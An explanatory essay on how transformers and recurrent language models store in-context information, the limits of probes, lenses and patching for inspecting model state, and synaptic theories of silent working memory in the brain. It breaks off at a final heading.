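# Where in-context information is stored and what that means for inspecting model state

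## What a model carries from one token to the next

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time, adds it to the text, and predicts again. Training sets the network's parameters, or slow weights, and ordinary use does not change them. Yet a model can answer questions about a document written after training ended, so the information it takes from that document must be stored somewhere other than the slow weights until it answers.

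Where a model stores in-context information depends on its architecture, which matters to anyone inspecting its internal state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic read words such as "fake" and "fictional" from a model's internal state during a safety evaluation. With this kind of inspection, researchers can find only information that is stored where they look and in a form they can decode.

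### One name through a transformer

For example, a prompt might begin "The nurse on duty tonight is Marta", discuss the weather and the car park, and end "The nurse's name is". We assume that "Marta" is a single token at position 7 and that the prompt's last token is at position 47. A competent model continues with "Marta".

Most current language models are transformers, or contain large parts of one. A transformer is a stack of layers (34 in Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model). At each token position it keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, called the residual stream. Before the first layer, this vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each layer reads the vector, computes something and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does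 no processing itself, since it is just the sum of the token's starting vector and all the layers' outputs so far. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Within a layer, the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Only attention moves anything from one position to another. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write it step by step:

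$$q_t = W^Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W^K x_t, \qquad v_t = W^V x_t$$

$$K_t = [K_{t-1},\, k_t], \qquad V_t = [V_{t-1},\, v_t]$$

$$y_t = V_t\,\mathrm{softmax}(K_t^{\top} q_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \alpha_{t,\tau}\, v_\tau$$

Here $x_t$ is the residual stream at position $t$, and the three matrices $W$ are slow weights. They turn $x_t$ into a query, a key and a value. The square brackets mean that the new key and value join the earlier ones as an extra column. The model then compares the query with every key so far; the softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights $\alpha$ that add up to one, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. (Working models also rescale the scores and run several such "heads" side by side in each layer.)

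At position 7, every layer computes a key and a value from the residual stream of "Marta" and appends them to its cache. Once the top layer has finished, the software discards the residual stream and queries at that position. The tokens about the weather add their own columns and leave column 7 unchanged. In some layers, the query computed from the residual stream at position 47 matches key 7 far better than any other key. Those layers give nearly all the attention weight to $v_7$ and add the result to the residual stream at position 47, and "Marta" gets the top score. In practice, the model processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, the prefill, with a mask that stops each position from attending to later ones, and the result is the same.

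When the prompt mentions a nurse, a doctor and a porter, it is less clear what the query matches on. In the prevailing account, the model uses position. It identifies the nurse as part of, say, the second pair and retrieves the name from that pair. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) adds two alternatives, a lexical mechanism that looks for the pair containing the word "nurse" and a reflexive mechanism that uses a pointer from the name to itself. The lexical mechanism fails when the name comes first, as in "Marta is the nurse", because the model computes the key for "Marta" before it processes the word "nurse".

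The stored keys and values form the attention cache, or KV cache. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives its size per token as twice the number of layers, times the number of key-value heads, times the length of each key, times the bytes per number. For Gemma 3-4B, that is 2 × 34 × 4 × 256 × 2 bytes, or 136 KB for the token "Marta". One residual stream vector takes up only 5 KB, and a model could in principle recompute the keys and values from it.

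### The same name through a recurrent model

A recurrent model keeps no column for each token. It has a recurrent state of fixed size, which every new token updates. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, give the update in schematic form for Mamba, a family of recurrent language models:

$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t + D_t\, x_t$$

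The matrix $A_t$ determines how much of the old state is kept, $B_t$ what is added to the state from the current token, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out of the state. A Mamba model also has layers and a residual stream, and each recurrent layer has its own state. Wang and Reid describe the residual stream as local to the token and the state as a compression of everything before that token.

"Marta" enters the state at position 7 as $B_7 x_7$. Then the next token arrives and multiplies the whole state by $A_8$, and so on, until at position 47 what remains of the name is

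$$A_{47} A_{46} \cdots A_8\, B_7 x_7$$

added to the remains of every other token. If each $A$ were just the number 0.99, two thirds of the original signal would survive the forty steps; at 0.9, less than two per cent would. Mamba models therefore compute these quantities from the current token, so that training can produce a model that holds on to a name while it passes over the car park. But nothing in $s_{47}$ corresponds to column 7. The name has to be recoverable from a mixture.

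Irie and Gershman sort the quantities in both kinds of model by how long they last:

| | Gone after the step | Kept for later steps | Fixed since training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | residual stream $x_t$, query $q_t$, attention weights $\alpha$, output $y_t$ | keys $K_t$ and values $V_t$, one column longer at each token | $W^Q$, $W^K$, $W^V$, feed-forward weights, unembedding |
| Recurrent model | residual stream $x_t$, output $y_t$, the token's own $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$, $D_t$ | state $s_t$, which replaces $s_{t-1}$ | the weights that compute $A_t$, $B_t$, $C_t$ from the token, feed-forward weights, unembedding |

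### No source beyond the text

The slow weights and the text so far determine everything in the first two columns. Running the same model on the same 47 tokens produces the same cache or state, apart from rounding differences. This is still true when the model draws its next token at random from the predicted distribution, as models usually do. The draw adds something new, but the drawn token becomes part of the text, and later states depend on the draw only through that token.

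Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the internal vectors of BERT, an earlier text-encoding model, contain no more information about any property of a sentence than the sentence itself does. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem which holds that computing on data cannot add information to it, and the same reasoning applies to any deterministic network. So it makes little sense to search a model's state for information about the conversation that the conversation itself lacks. States differ in the form in which they hold the information and in how easily a later computation can use it.

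A transformer's state holds very nearly everything that the text held. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost surely lead to different vectors at the last token, and reports no collisions among some five billion pairs of real prompts. It also introduces SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the vectors at all positions of one layer. SipIt tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the observed vector, fixes that token, and moves on to the second. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through the small model GPT-2, it got every token right in 28 seconds on average. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is in computing it.

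However, the theorem applies to vectors of real numbers, and computers store numbers with finite precision. A vector of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers holds 40,960 bits, and a token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so some prompts longer than about 2,400 tokens must share a last-token vector. The attention cache avoids this limit because it grows with the text, but a recurrent state has a fixed size and must lose information when the text is long enough.

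### Present, readable, used

Three claims about the nurse's name are easy to confuse. The name is *present* in a state if the state depends on the name in a way that some computation, however laborious, could recover. It is *readable* if a particular tool does recover it. It is *used* if removing or replacing it changes what the model does.

A toy model shows that whether a tool can read information from a state doesn't determine whether the model uses it. Suppose the nurse is either Marta or Peter, and the state consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1. The first, $a$, encodes something unrelated, such as whether the shift is by day or by night. The second, $b$, equals $a$ if the nurse is Marta and $-a$ if the nurse is Peter. The name is present in the state because $a \times b$ is +1 for Marta and −1 for Peter. But no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ separates the two names, so a tool that can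 only form weighted sums will miss it. If the model's output step multiplies the two numbers, the model also uses the name, and flipping the sign of $b$ changes the answer from Marta to Peter. Now suppose the state has a third number, $c$, which is +1 for Marta and −1 for Peter, and every later weight that touches $c$ is zero. Even the weighted-sum tool can read the name from $c$, but overwriting $c$ doesn't change the model's answer.

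A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors to predict some property, such as the name. The most common kind uses a weighted sum of a vector's entries. A probe's accuracy on new examples indicates how accessible the property is, but *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses that it doesn't show whether the model uses the property.

*Othello-GPT*, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, is a well-known counterpart to the first half of the toy. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) found that linear probes predicted the contents of each square poorly, while probes with one extra layer did far better. The extra layer barely helped on an untrained network, so the probe's power did not explain the improvement. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear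 probes work if they predict "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, because the model encodes each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. Recovering the colour requires combining that code with whose turn it is, just as recovering the name in the toy requires both $a$ and $b$.

Researchers disagree about how strong a probe should be. Pimentel and colleagues recommend the best-performing probe available, however complex, since any success sets a lower bound on the information present. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) objects that a probe able to approximate any function may succeed through its own expressive power. Pimentel and colleagues would be right if the question were whether the information is present. In a transformer that is seldom in doubt, so a weak probe is more useful, because it tests whether the information is in a form that one simple later step could pick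 up. But a weak probe's failure proves little. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) trained a probe to find the path a model had not chosen in simple symbolic environments. The probe scored 0.020, against 0.195 for a baseline that had only the text and the model's choice. Sion cautions that a failed detection shows the limits of one probe on one set of cases and does not show that the information is absent.

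A lens maps an internal vector to a ranked list of vocabulary words and needs no labelled examples. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's own unembedding to a middle layer as if it were the last. The newer Jacobian lens corrects for what the remaining layers would have done. A lens can only return words, and in its basic form only words that are single tokens.

Patching tests whether a model uses the information held in part of its internal state. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, one with Marta and one with Peter, copies that part of the state from the second run into the first, and lets the first run finish. If replacing column 7 of the cache changes the answer to "Peter", the model was using what that column held.

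Without such an intervention, claims that a model has information but fails to use it need care. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, used a task close to the nurse prompt. Their prompt had a line "KEY1 = [apple]", filler, a competing line for KEY2, more filler, then a question about KEY1. When Qwen2.5-3B picked the wrong word after stretches of 256 filler tokens, a linear probe on the final residual stream still found the right one 74 per cent of the time, against about 2 per cent by chance. Karim and colleagues call this "present but not used", which is a fair description of the chosen word but does not show that the information failed to reach the output scores. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give a counterexample in which the right answer is either 0 or 1. The score for 0 is always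 0, and the score for 1 is −2 when the right answer is 0 and −1 when it is 1. The model therefore always picks 0, even though the right answer can always be worked out from its scores. They also compared decoders on the errors of a fully trained 1.4-billion-parameter model. The decoder given the final state did no better than the one given only the scores, though the test was weak, with 20 training examples per class.

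Probing and patching can disagree in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes recovered the count well from the vectors at the objects' positions, but patching those vectors had no effect. In the middle layers, probes recovered little, but patching flipped the answer. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found that recurrent networks with a state of only 48 numbers repeated sequences of up to nine random symbols with 95 per cent accuracy, so the networks must have stored and used the symbols. Yet swapping linear subspaces of the state, one for each position, never produced the intended sequence. The networks had stored each position at a different magnitude, and an intervention designed for that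 scheme worked 83 per cent of the time.

### Why "activations or weights" is a poor choice

People who work with these tools often divide a model into activations, which the model computes anew for each input, and weights, which training fixes. The attention cache fits neither description. The key for "Marta" is computed like any activation, by multiplying a vector by a fixed matrix. But at position 47, most of $K$ existed before the step began, and $K$ multiplies an incoming query as a weight matrix multiplies its input. The whole expression $V\,\mathrm{softmax}(K^{\top} q)$ has the form of a small two-layer network whose weight matrices are both computed from the text so far. Some recurrent states act on queries in the same way, and the literature calls them fast weights.

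It helps more to know when a quantity was written and which later computations can access it. Predicting the next word at position 30, in the middle of the car park passage, does not require the nurse, so a probe on the residual stream there may well find no name, and patching that vector may not change the final answer. The transformer can still retrieve the name, because column 7 remains in the cache at every layer and position 47 can attend to it directly. A purely recurrent model has no such cache, so if the name is not in its recurrent state at position 30, it can only guess the answer.

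## How synapses could hold a working memory

A brain that has just heard a name cannot replay the sound, much as a recurrent model cannot reread its input. Working memory is the ability to keep and manipulate information over such short periods. For about fifty years, the standard account has been that neurons hold this information in their firing.

### Firing that sustains itself

In 1971 two groups independently reported neurons in monkeys that fired faster while the animals waited to respond to a cue. *50 years of mnemonic persistent activity* (Wang, 2021) describes the theory that grew from these recordings. A cue makes the neurons that represent an item fire, and they keep firing after the cue has gone because they excite one another. Each remembered item is an attractor, a state the network returns to after a small disturbance. The resting state is also an attractor, so one strong input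 can switch the network from rest to a memory and a second can switch it back.

In the early models of this kind, the current memory exists only in the firing of neurons. Long-term learning sets the strengths of the synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, and these strengths stay fixed during the task, like a language model's slow weights.

Researchers looked for an alternative mainly because firing uses energy and often lapses during the delay. *Robust and brain-like working memory through short-term synaptic plasticity* (Kozachkov, Tauber and colleagues, 2022) points out that most neurons fire only sparsely on any single trial, and that averaging over many trials can make sparse firing look continuous. The energy argument is the weaker of the two. Wang shows that firing rates across the prefrontal cortex have nearly the same distribution during the delay as before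 the cue, presumably because some neurons slow down while those that represent the item speed up. If so, persistent activity adds little to the brain's energy use. The lapses are harder to reconcile with persistent activity, because a memory that exists only in firing should vanish when the firing stops.

### A memory in the release of transmitter

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks proposed in *Synaptic theory of working memory* (2008) that synapses hold the memory through such gaps. When a neuron fires a spike, calcium enters its terminals, and they release a chemical transmitter onto the neurons it contacts. While the calcium lingers, the next spike releases a larger fraction of the available transmitter, an effect known as facilitation. But each release also uses up transmitter, which takes time to replace, and this reduces later releases, an effect known as depression.

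Tiddia, Golosio and colleagues (2022), in *Simulations of working memory spiking networks driven by short-term plasticity*, rebuilt the model and write the two processes as

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{U-u}{\tau_f} + U(1-u)\sum_s \delta(t-t_s)$$

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{1-x}{\tau_d} - u\,x\sum_s \delta(t-t_s)$$

Here $x$ is the share of transmitter still available, $u$ is the fraction of it that a spike releases, and the $t_s$ are the times at which the sending neuron fires. The delta terms are jumps at those times. Each spike moves $u$ towards 1 by a fraction $U$ of the remaining distance and subtracts $ux$ from $x$. Between spikes, $u$ falls back to its baseline $U$ and $x$ rises back to 1. The effective strength of the synapse is $J \cdot u \cdot x$, where $J$ is the fixed strength left by long-term learning.

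The memory depends on a difference in speed. Tiddia and colleagues follow the original paper in setting $\tau_f$, the decay time of facilitation, to 1.5 seconds, and $\tau_d$, the recovery time of the transmitter, to 0.2 seconds. Suppose that $U$ is 0.2. Six spikes in quick succession lift $u$ from 0.2 to about 0.8 and use up nearly all the transmitter. After the last spike,

$$u(t) = 0.2 + 0.6\,e^{-t/1.5}, \qquad x(t) \approx 1 - e^{-t/0.2}$$

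| Seconds since the burst | $u$ | $x$ | $u \cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.28 |

An idle synapse has $u \cdot x = 0.2$. One second after the burst, the active neuron's synapses are therefore about 2.5 times as strong as idle ones with the same $J$, and after three seconds they are still 1.4 times as strong, even if the neuron has not fired again.

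This difference is useful only if it can be turned back into firing. Tiddia and colleagues simulated 8,000 excitatory and 2,000 inhibitory neurons. Five groups of 800 excitatory neurons each represented one item, with stronger connections within groups than between them. An extra current drove one group for 350 milliseconds. When the current stopped, the group's average firing rate was not significantly different from its ordinary rate. All the excitatory neurons then received the same input, and only the group that had received the current responded, with a single synchronised burst (a "population spike").

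Every group receives the same input, so the information about the item must come from the synapses. In the loaded group, each spike has a larger effect on neighbouring neurons, whose own spikes also have a larger effect. This feedback makes the group fire in a burst, which excites inhibitory neurons that keep the other groups quiet. The burst also raises $u$ again, so reading the memory renews it.

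During the delay, the synapses hold the item even though the average firing rate doesn't reveal it, and the network uses it when the input arrives. It is still unclear how much of a trace is enough for revival. *Activity Regeneration from Silent States in Neuronal Networks with Transient Synaptic Memory* (2026) models synapses with finite lifetimes and treats revival as something to predict from a single snapshot of the synapses, taken after all firing has stopped.

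The silent regime is one of three in the simulation. With more background input, the loaded group bursts by itself about every 300 milliseconds, each time after $x$ has recovered, and each burst restores $u$. With still more input, the group fires continuously and without synchrony. From a baseline of 0.7 spikes per second, its firing rate rises by about 4 in the bursting regime and 7 in the continuous one. Wang counts the repeated bursts as an attractor, and on that reading only the silent regime differs from the older account.

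Facilitation can strengthen persistent activity. Barak and Tsodyks (2007), in *Persistent Activity in Neural Networks with Dynamic Synapses*, analysed how different mixtures of facilitation and depression change how attractor states emerge. Rolls, Dempere-Marco and Deco (2013), in *Holding Multiple Items in Short Term Memory*, kept nine items active at once in a simulated network with facilitation, and many fewer in the same network without it. So evidence that prefrontal synapses facilitate doesn't settle whether a memory is held without persistent activity.

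In the bursting regime, the number of items the network can hold depends on how slowly $u$ decays. Two loaded groups take turns bursting because each burst suppresses the other group. Each additional item lengthens the wait between a group's bursts, so $u$ falls further before the next one. Tiddia and colleagues could maintain three items with a decay time of 1.5 seconds, four with 2 seconds, and all five with 3 seconds.

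### Order, timing and chunks

Synaptic facilitation fades quickly. In the example above, $u$ is within a thousandth of its baseline after ten seconds, yet some experiments on people suggest that a memory can return after a silence of about that length. The original model also loses the order of the items, because once several groups are bursting in turn, their synapses soon reach the same levels, whichever item came first.

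Mongillo and Tsodyks (2025) address both problems by adding synaptic augmentation, a slower strengthening that lasts for tens of seconds. Grover and Heintschel (2026), in *Temporal Information*, explain how it could record time. Each burst adds a little augmentation to the group's synapses, and very little of it fades before the next. If "apple" came first, "car" second and "elephant" third, the apple group has had the most bursts, so its synapses are the strongest. The level of augmentation therefore indicates how long an item has been in memory.

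Before the order is read out, the network goes quiet for a few seconds, so that facilitation fades while augmentation stays almost unchanged. Increasing the background input then makes the most augmented group burst first, the next most augmented second, and so on. In the simulations, this replays three items in about 250 milliseconds, roughly ten times faster than they arrived. Augmentation also extends how long an item can be held without activity, so a group that stops bursting for eight seconds can start again when its input returns.

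The record of order can persist while the group is silent, but only bursts of firing can create it. If the group never bursts, no gradient forms, and if it fires continuously, augmentation soon reaches its maximum for every item. Grover and Heintschel use the model to predict that disrupting augmentation should damage memory for order and timing but leave memory for the items intact, which an experiment could test. They describe the model as conceptual because it isn't based on particular neural recordings.

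*Synaptic Theory of Chunking in Working Memory* uses augmentation to explain why people remember more when they can group items, as they do with the digits of a telephone number. After a pause in the sequence, a "chunking" group of neurons becomes active and suppresses the item groups that have just been bursting. These groups fall silent but keep their augmentation, and can resume bursting when the chunking group stops suppressing them. While they are silent, only the chunking group takes up a place among the active groups.

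In the model, a network that can keep $C$ groups active can recall at most $2^{C-1}$ items in full, or eight when $C$ is four. Eight items form four pairs, and the pairs form two larger chunks. To reach the first item, the network opens one large chunk into its two pairs and then opens one pair into its two items. The four active groups are then those two items, the other pair and the other large chunk. Another level of grouping would double the number of items and add one more active group.

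Reviewers of the model at the journal *eLife* point out that the modellers supplied parts of this by hand. Outside signals trigger the formation of each chunk, and an outside controller selects which chunk to open during recall. One reviewer adds that, when there are too many items, the simulated network seems to lose the latest ones, whereas people tend to remember those best. The capacity formula still helps show what grouping could achieve, but it is weak evidence that synapses group items this way.

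### Marking neurons and storing pairs

A second limitation applies whatever the time constants are. The equations for $u$ and $x$ depend only on the sending neuron's spikes, so all the facilitating synapses a neuron makes onto others strengthen and weaken together. In a network of $N$ neurons, facilitation therefore stores one value of $u$ per neuron, however many synapses there are.

Suppose you hear that the nurse is Marta and the doctor is Peter, and that your brain has one group of neurons for each of these four words. Facilitation marks all four groups as recently active. But it would leave the same four marks if the nurse were Peter and the doctor Marta. A dedicated group for "Marta the nurse" would solve the problem, but long-term learning would have had to create it beforehand. (Augmentation might help a little, because words that arrived together would have similar levels, but then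 the pairing depends on timing alone.)

Hebbian plasticity changes a synapse according to the activity of both the neurons it connects. Clark and Abbott (2023), in *Theory of Coupled Neuronal-Synaptic Dynamics*, use the rule

$$p\,\frac{dA_{ij}}{dt} = -A_{ij} + \frac{k}{N}\,\phi_i\,\phi_j$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the temporary change in the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $\phi_i$ and $\phi_j$ are the two activities, $k$ is the strength of the plasticity, and $p$ is the time over which the change fades, measured in units of a neuron's own decay time. If the nurse and Marta groups are active together, the synapses between them grow, and those between nurse and Peter don't. Activating the nurse group later then drives the Marta group more than the Peter group. The fast-weight matrices of machine learning store pairs in the same way, and Clark and Abbott describe their model as essentially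 the continuous-time counterpart of one such proposal.

When Clark and Abbott replace the Hebbian rule in their network with plasticity that depends only on the sending neuron, the new rule merely adds an effective constant input to each neuron. Their network starts from random connections, however, whereas in the model of Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks the strong connections inside each group already exist, and facilitation only has to select among them.

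Fiebig and Lansner (2017), in *A Spiking Working Memory Model Based on Hebbian Short-Term Potentiation*, built a working-memory model on fast Hebbian plasticity because facilitation cannot encode new associations. They simulated a task in which people hear a list of words and immediately recall as many as they can. Their network also reactivates its memories in brief bursts, so an experimenter could not tell from bursts alone which kind of plasticity is at work. The chunking model also needs associative storage, because a chunk records which items belong together. It relies on rapid changes in the inhibitory connections between a chunking group and its items.

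Facilitation has the better experimental support. Physiologists have measured it in the prefrontal cortex and know a good deal about its mechanism. *Short-term plasticity recalls forgotten memories through a trampoline mechanism* (2025) cites a growing body of work on short-lived plasticity that depends on both neurons, but it is much less certain that this plasticity can form fast enough in the cortex to support working memory. Facilitation would be enough to remember which of several familiar items has just appeared. Remembering a new pairing, such as Marta and the nurse, seems to require something like the Hebbian rule, unless the neurons hold the pairing in their firing.

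### What training selects

A hand-built model can show that a mechanism works, but not that a network would adopt it when persistent activity is also available. Masse and colleagues, whose 2019 results Wang reviews, let training determine whether networks would use the mechanism. They gave recurrent networks synapses with short-term plasticity, some mainly facilitating and others mainly depressing, and trained them on memory tasks. Then they decoded the remembered stimulus separately from the firing and from the synaptic efficacies.

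In one task, the network received a direction of motion and, after a delay, had to report whether a second direction matched it. With a short delay, the firing held little information about the first direction, and the synapses were enough to store it. As the delay grew longer than the synapses' time constants, the trained networks relied more on persistent activity, so the first direction became easier to decode from the firing. When the network had to compare the second direction with the first rotated by 90 degrees, persistent activity appeared even with a short delay. Across nine tasks, the more a task required the network to transform the remembered information, the better the researchers could decode the memory from the firing at the end of the delay.

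Wang concludes that silent synaptic traces can support passive short-term storage but not working memory proper, which also has to manipulate information and protect it from distraction. The point about manipulation is persuasive, because a facilitated synapse has no effect until a spike passes through it. A network therefore cannot rotate a direction stored there without firing. But a person may hold several items and work on only one of them, so the others could still be stored silently.

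Kozachkov and colleagues' evidence on distraction is less favourable to Wang. They trained a monkey to view an object, wait between one and four seconds, and choose the same object from several. On half the trials, an irrelevant object appeared midway through the delay. The monkey was right about 99 per cent of the time. Yet a linear decoder, given the activity at 256 electrodes in the prefrontal cortex, could identify the first object for only about a second after it disappeared, and its accuracy then fell towards chance. A second decoder could still distinguish activity during the delay from activity before the object appeared, so the neurons had not returned to their earlier state.

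The researchers then trained about 2,000 artificial networks on the task. Some had synapses that stayed fixed after training. Others had plastic synapses, which followed either the facilitation and depression of Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks or a rule that depended on both neurons. All types learned the task. In the fixed networks, a decoder could read the object from the activity throughout the delay. In the plastic networks, decoding from the activity became less accurate, as it had in the monkey, while decoding from the synaptic weights remained accurate. The plastic networks were more than 90 per cent correct with or without the distractor.

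So a network with plastic synapses can withstand distraction. But this distraction was easy, because the irrelevant objects were never the ones to remember, and training could teach the network to ignore them. Wang's objection is stronger when the distractor could have been the target, because a passive trace would then be strongest for whatever came last.

Kozachkov and colleagues call the plastic networks more "brain-like" based on how closely each network's decoding accuracy over time correlated with the monkey's. A network scores well if its activity becomes uninformative at about the same time as the monkey's, regardless of what stores the object in the meantime. The scores are therefore evidence against sustained, readable firing as the only store, at least in this task, but they provide little evidence about which synaptic rule the brain uses. The network with the highest scores used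 a partly anti-Hebbian rule, which weakens excitatory connections between neurons that are active together. The recordings come from one animal, and the researchers call for replication.

The plastic networks still performed well after losing as many as half their synapses, whereas the fixed networks deteriorated badly after losing 10 to 20 per cent. The fixed networks tended to cope better with noise in the activity. Two standard machine-learning architectures, the LSTM and the GRU, were the most robust to both synapse loss and noise but were among the least brain-like, so robustness is a poor guide to where a brain keeps its memories.

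### When neurons and synapses hold the memory together

In these plastic networks, the distractor's effect on the synaptic weights faded several times more slowly than the synapses' time constant would suggest. The firing and the synapses were each changing the other, which makes it hard to say whether the memory was held in the firing or in the synapses.

Clark and Abbott studied this loop mathematically. Each connection in their network is the sum of a fixed random strength $J_{ij}$ and a changing Hebbian part $A_{ij}$. With weak plasticity and strong enough random connections, the activity is chaotic, meaning it never settles and tiny differences grow quickly. Stronger plasticity slows the activity because $A$ keeps pulling the neurons back towards the states they have just left.

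If the plasticity suddenly stops and $A$ keeps its current values, the network's behavior depends on $k$. When $k$ is small, the neurons stay chaotic and retain no trace of the state they were in. When $k$ is larger, they fluctuate around that state. When $k$ is large enough, they settle into a fixed pattern close to it and stay there until the plasticity resumes. Clark and Abbott call this last case "freezable chaos", and Clark calls it "frozen chaos" in *Understanding short-term memory through neuronal plasticity*, a column for general readers. Freezable chaos lets the network store nearly any momentary state, including one it has never learned, but something outside the model has to stop the plasticity at the right moment.

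In the frozen memory, the neurons remain active in the stored pattern, but the synaptic changes that hold them there are tiny. In a network of $N$ neurons, a typical fixed strength is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$ and a typical change is of order $1/N$. With 10,000 neurons, the change is about a hundred times smaller than the strength it modifies. The changes still control the network because they are coordinated. When the activity resembles a recent state, thousands of them push each neuron in a consistent direction, while the random strengths partly cancel. Clark and Abbott warn that an experiment measuring individual synapses could miss plasticity this small.

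Fast plasticity can also keep a memory active when its content is already stored in the fixed connections. The trampoline model adds fast plasticity to a Hopfield network, a classic design whose fixed weights store a set of patterns. The activity in such a network sometimes comes close to a stored pattern and then drifts away. *Transient dynamics of associative memory models* (2025) explains that fast plasticity temporarily reshapes the network's landscape during the visit, as a ball's weight deforms a trampoline, and so traps the activity near the pattern.

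*Associative synaptic plasticity creates dynamic persistent activity*, the 2025 successor to Clark and Abbott's study, removes the need for an outside signal to freeze the synapses. The same kind of network receives a rhythmic input, which is then switched off. Under suitable conditions, the neurons keep oscillating at a frequency that reflects the input's. The oscillation can last about ten times longer than the synapses' forgetting time because the firing keeps renewing the synaptic changes that sustain it. If the simulation prevents the neurons from altering the synapses after the input ends, the lasting oscillation does not appear.

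## Whether the brain's silent memories are really silent

A network with facilitating synapses can hold an item while its neurons fire at their ordinary rate. Showing that brains do this is harder, because most recording methods measure firing or its effects. Researchers usually ask people to remember two items, only one of which they need at first, and then look for the other in recordings of brain activity.

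### An item that drops out of the recordings

Rose, LaRocque and colleagues (2016), in *Reactivation of Latent Working Memories with Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation*, showed people two items on each trial, each from a different category (words, faces or directions of motion). A cue then indicated which item the first test would be about. After that test, a second cue indicated the item for a second test, which was the same item on half the trials and the other item on the rest. Between the two cues, the uncued item was outside the person's focus of attention but might still be needed.

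In the first experiment, people did the task in an fMRI scanner, which measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The researchers trained decoders on a simpler task with one item at a time, then used them to track both items in the main task. At first, the decoder evidence was higher for both items' categories than for the third category, which was absent from the trial. After the first cue, the evidence for the uncued item fell to the level of the absent category. If the second cue selected that item, the evidence rose again and people answered accurately, so they had kept the item in memory even when the decoders couldn't detect it.

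These decoders had been trained only on items that people were attending to. If the brain holds an unattended item in a different pattern of activity, the decoders would miss it even while neurons fired steadily. The later experiments used EEG, which records voltage at the scalp, and trained the decoders on the two-item task itself. Decoding of the uncued item still dropped to baseline.

Wolff, Jochim and colleagues (2017) addressed this problem more thoroughly in *Dynamic hidden states underlying working-memory-guided behavior*. In one experiment, 19 people saw two striped patches at random orientations and knew in advance which one would be tested first. For each patch separately, the analysis checked at every moment whether trials with similar orientations also had similar EEG patterns. It could therefore have detected a code that the brain uses only for items to be tested later, provided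 the code was strong enough to reach the scalp. The patch tested first stayed decodable until the end of the 1.2-second window, while the other was decodable only for about the first half second.

### Sending in a pulse

In the synaptic model, an item is stored in strengthened synapses, which have no effect until a spike arrives. A recording of quiet neurons therefore can't show which synapses are strengthened, but an input that makes every neuron fire can reveal the difference, because it revives only the stored item. The input is the same on every trial, so any trace of the item in the response must come from the state the network was in before the input.

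Rose and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head briefly induces a current in the cortex beneath it. They gave a single pulse two to three seconds after the first cue. Over 2,952 trials, the uncued item briefly became decodable again, then returned to baseline. This happened even when the pulse hit a region that responds most to another category, though the effect was larger and lasted longer when it hit the region for the item's own category. The statistical support is moderate, with a Bayes factor of 3.64, meaning the data were 3.64 times as likely if the pulse had an effect as if it had none. In a second group of people, the factor was 9.8.

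The second group also received pulses after the second cue, when the uncued item was no longer relevant. These pulses did not revive it, with a Bayes factor of 3.4 in favour of no effect. So a pulse does not revive just anything the person has recently seen. Fulvio and Postle (2020), in *Cognitive Control, Not Time, Determines the Status of Items in Working Memory*, noted that these irrelevant items had also spent longer in memory, which could have explained the difference, but they concluded that the cause was cognitive control rather than time.

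Because the decoders identified only categories, the pulse might have revived a general impression of faces but not the particular face. Rose and colleagues tested this through behavior. They told people to accept only the cued item, but sometimes showed them the waiting item at the test. After a pulse, people wrongly accepted the waiting item more often, but only at the first test, when that item might still be needed. This suggests that the pulse acted on the item itself.

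Wolff and colleagues showed people a 100-millisecond visual flash that was irrelevant to the task. They compare it to a sonar ping, which is always the same but returns an echo that depends on what it hits. In the experiment where people needed to remember two items, both could be decoded from the brain's response to the flash. The item to be tested second was decodable from 172 to 306 milliseconds after the flash, although its average decoding over a longer window was only just significant (P = 0.045). After the first test, the response to a second flash revealed the item still to be tested, while decoding of the one already tested no longer reached significance. In another experiment, 30 people received a cue that let them forget one of the two items. The response to the flash revealed the item they had kept and showed no sign of the other.

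The flash seems to make the memory detectable without reactivating it. The patterns the flash evoked did not resemble those from when people first saw the items. In a further experiment with 20 people, a flash shortly before the test did not make their answers more accurate. The magnetic pulse did change people's answers, so the two methods may affect the memory differently.

### What a ping cannot distinguish

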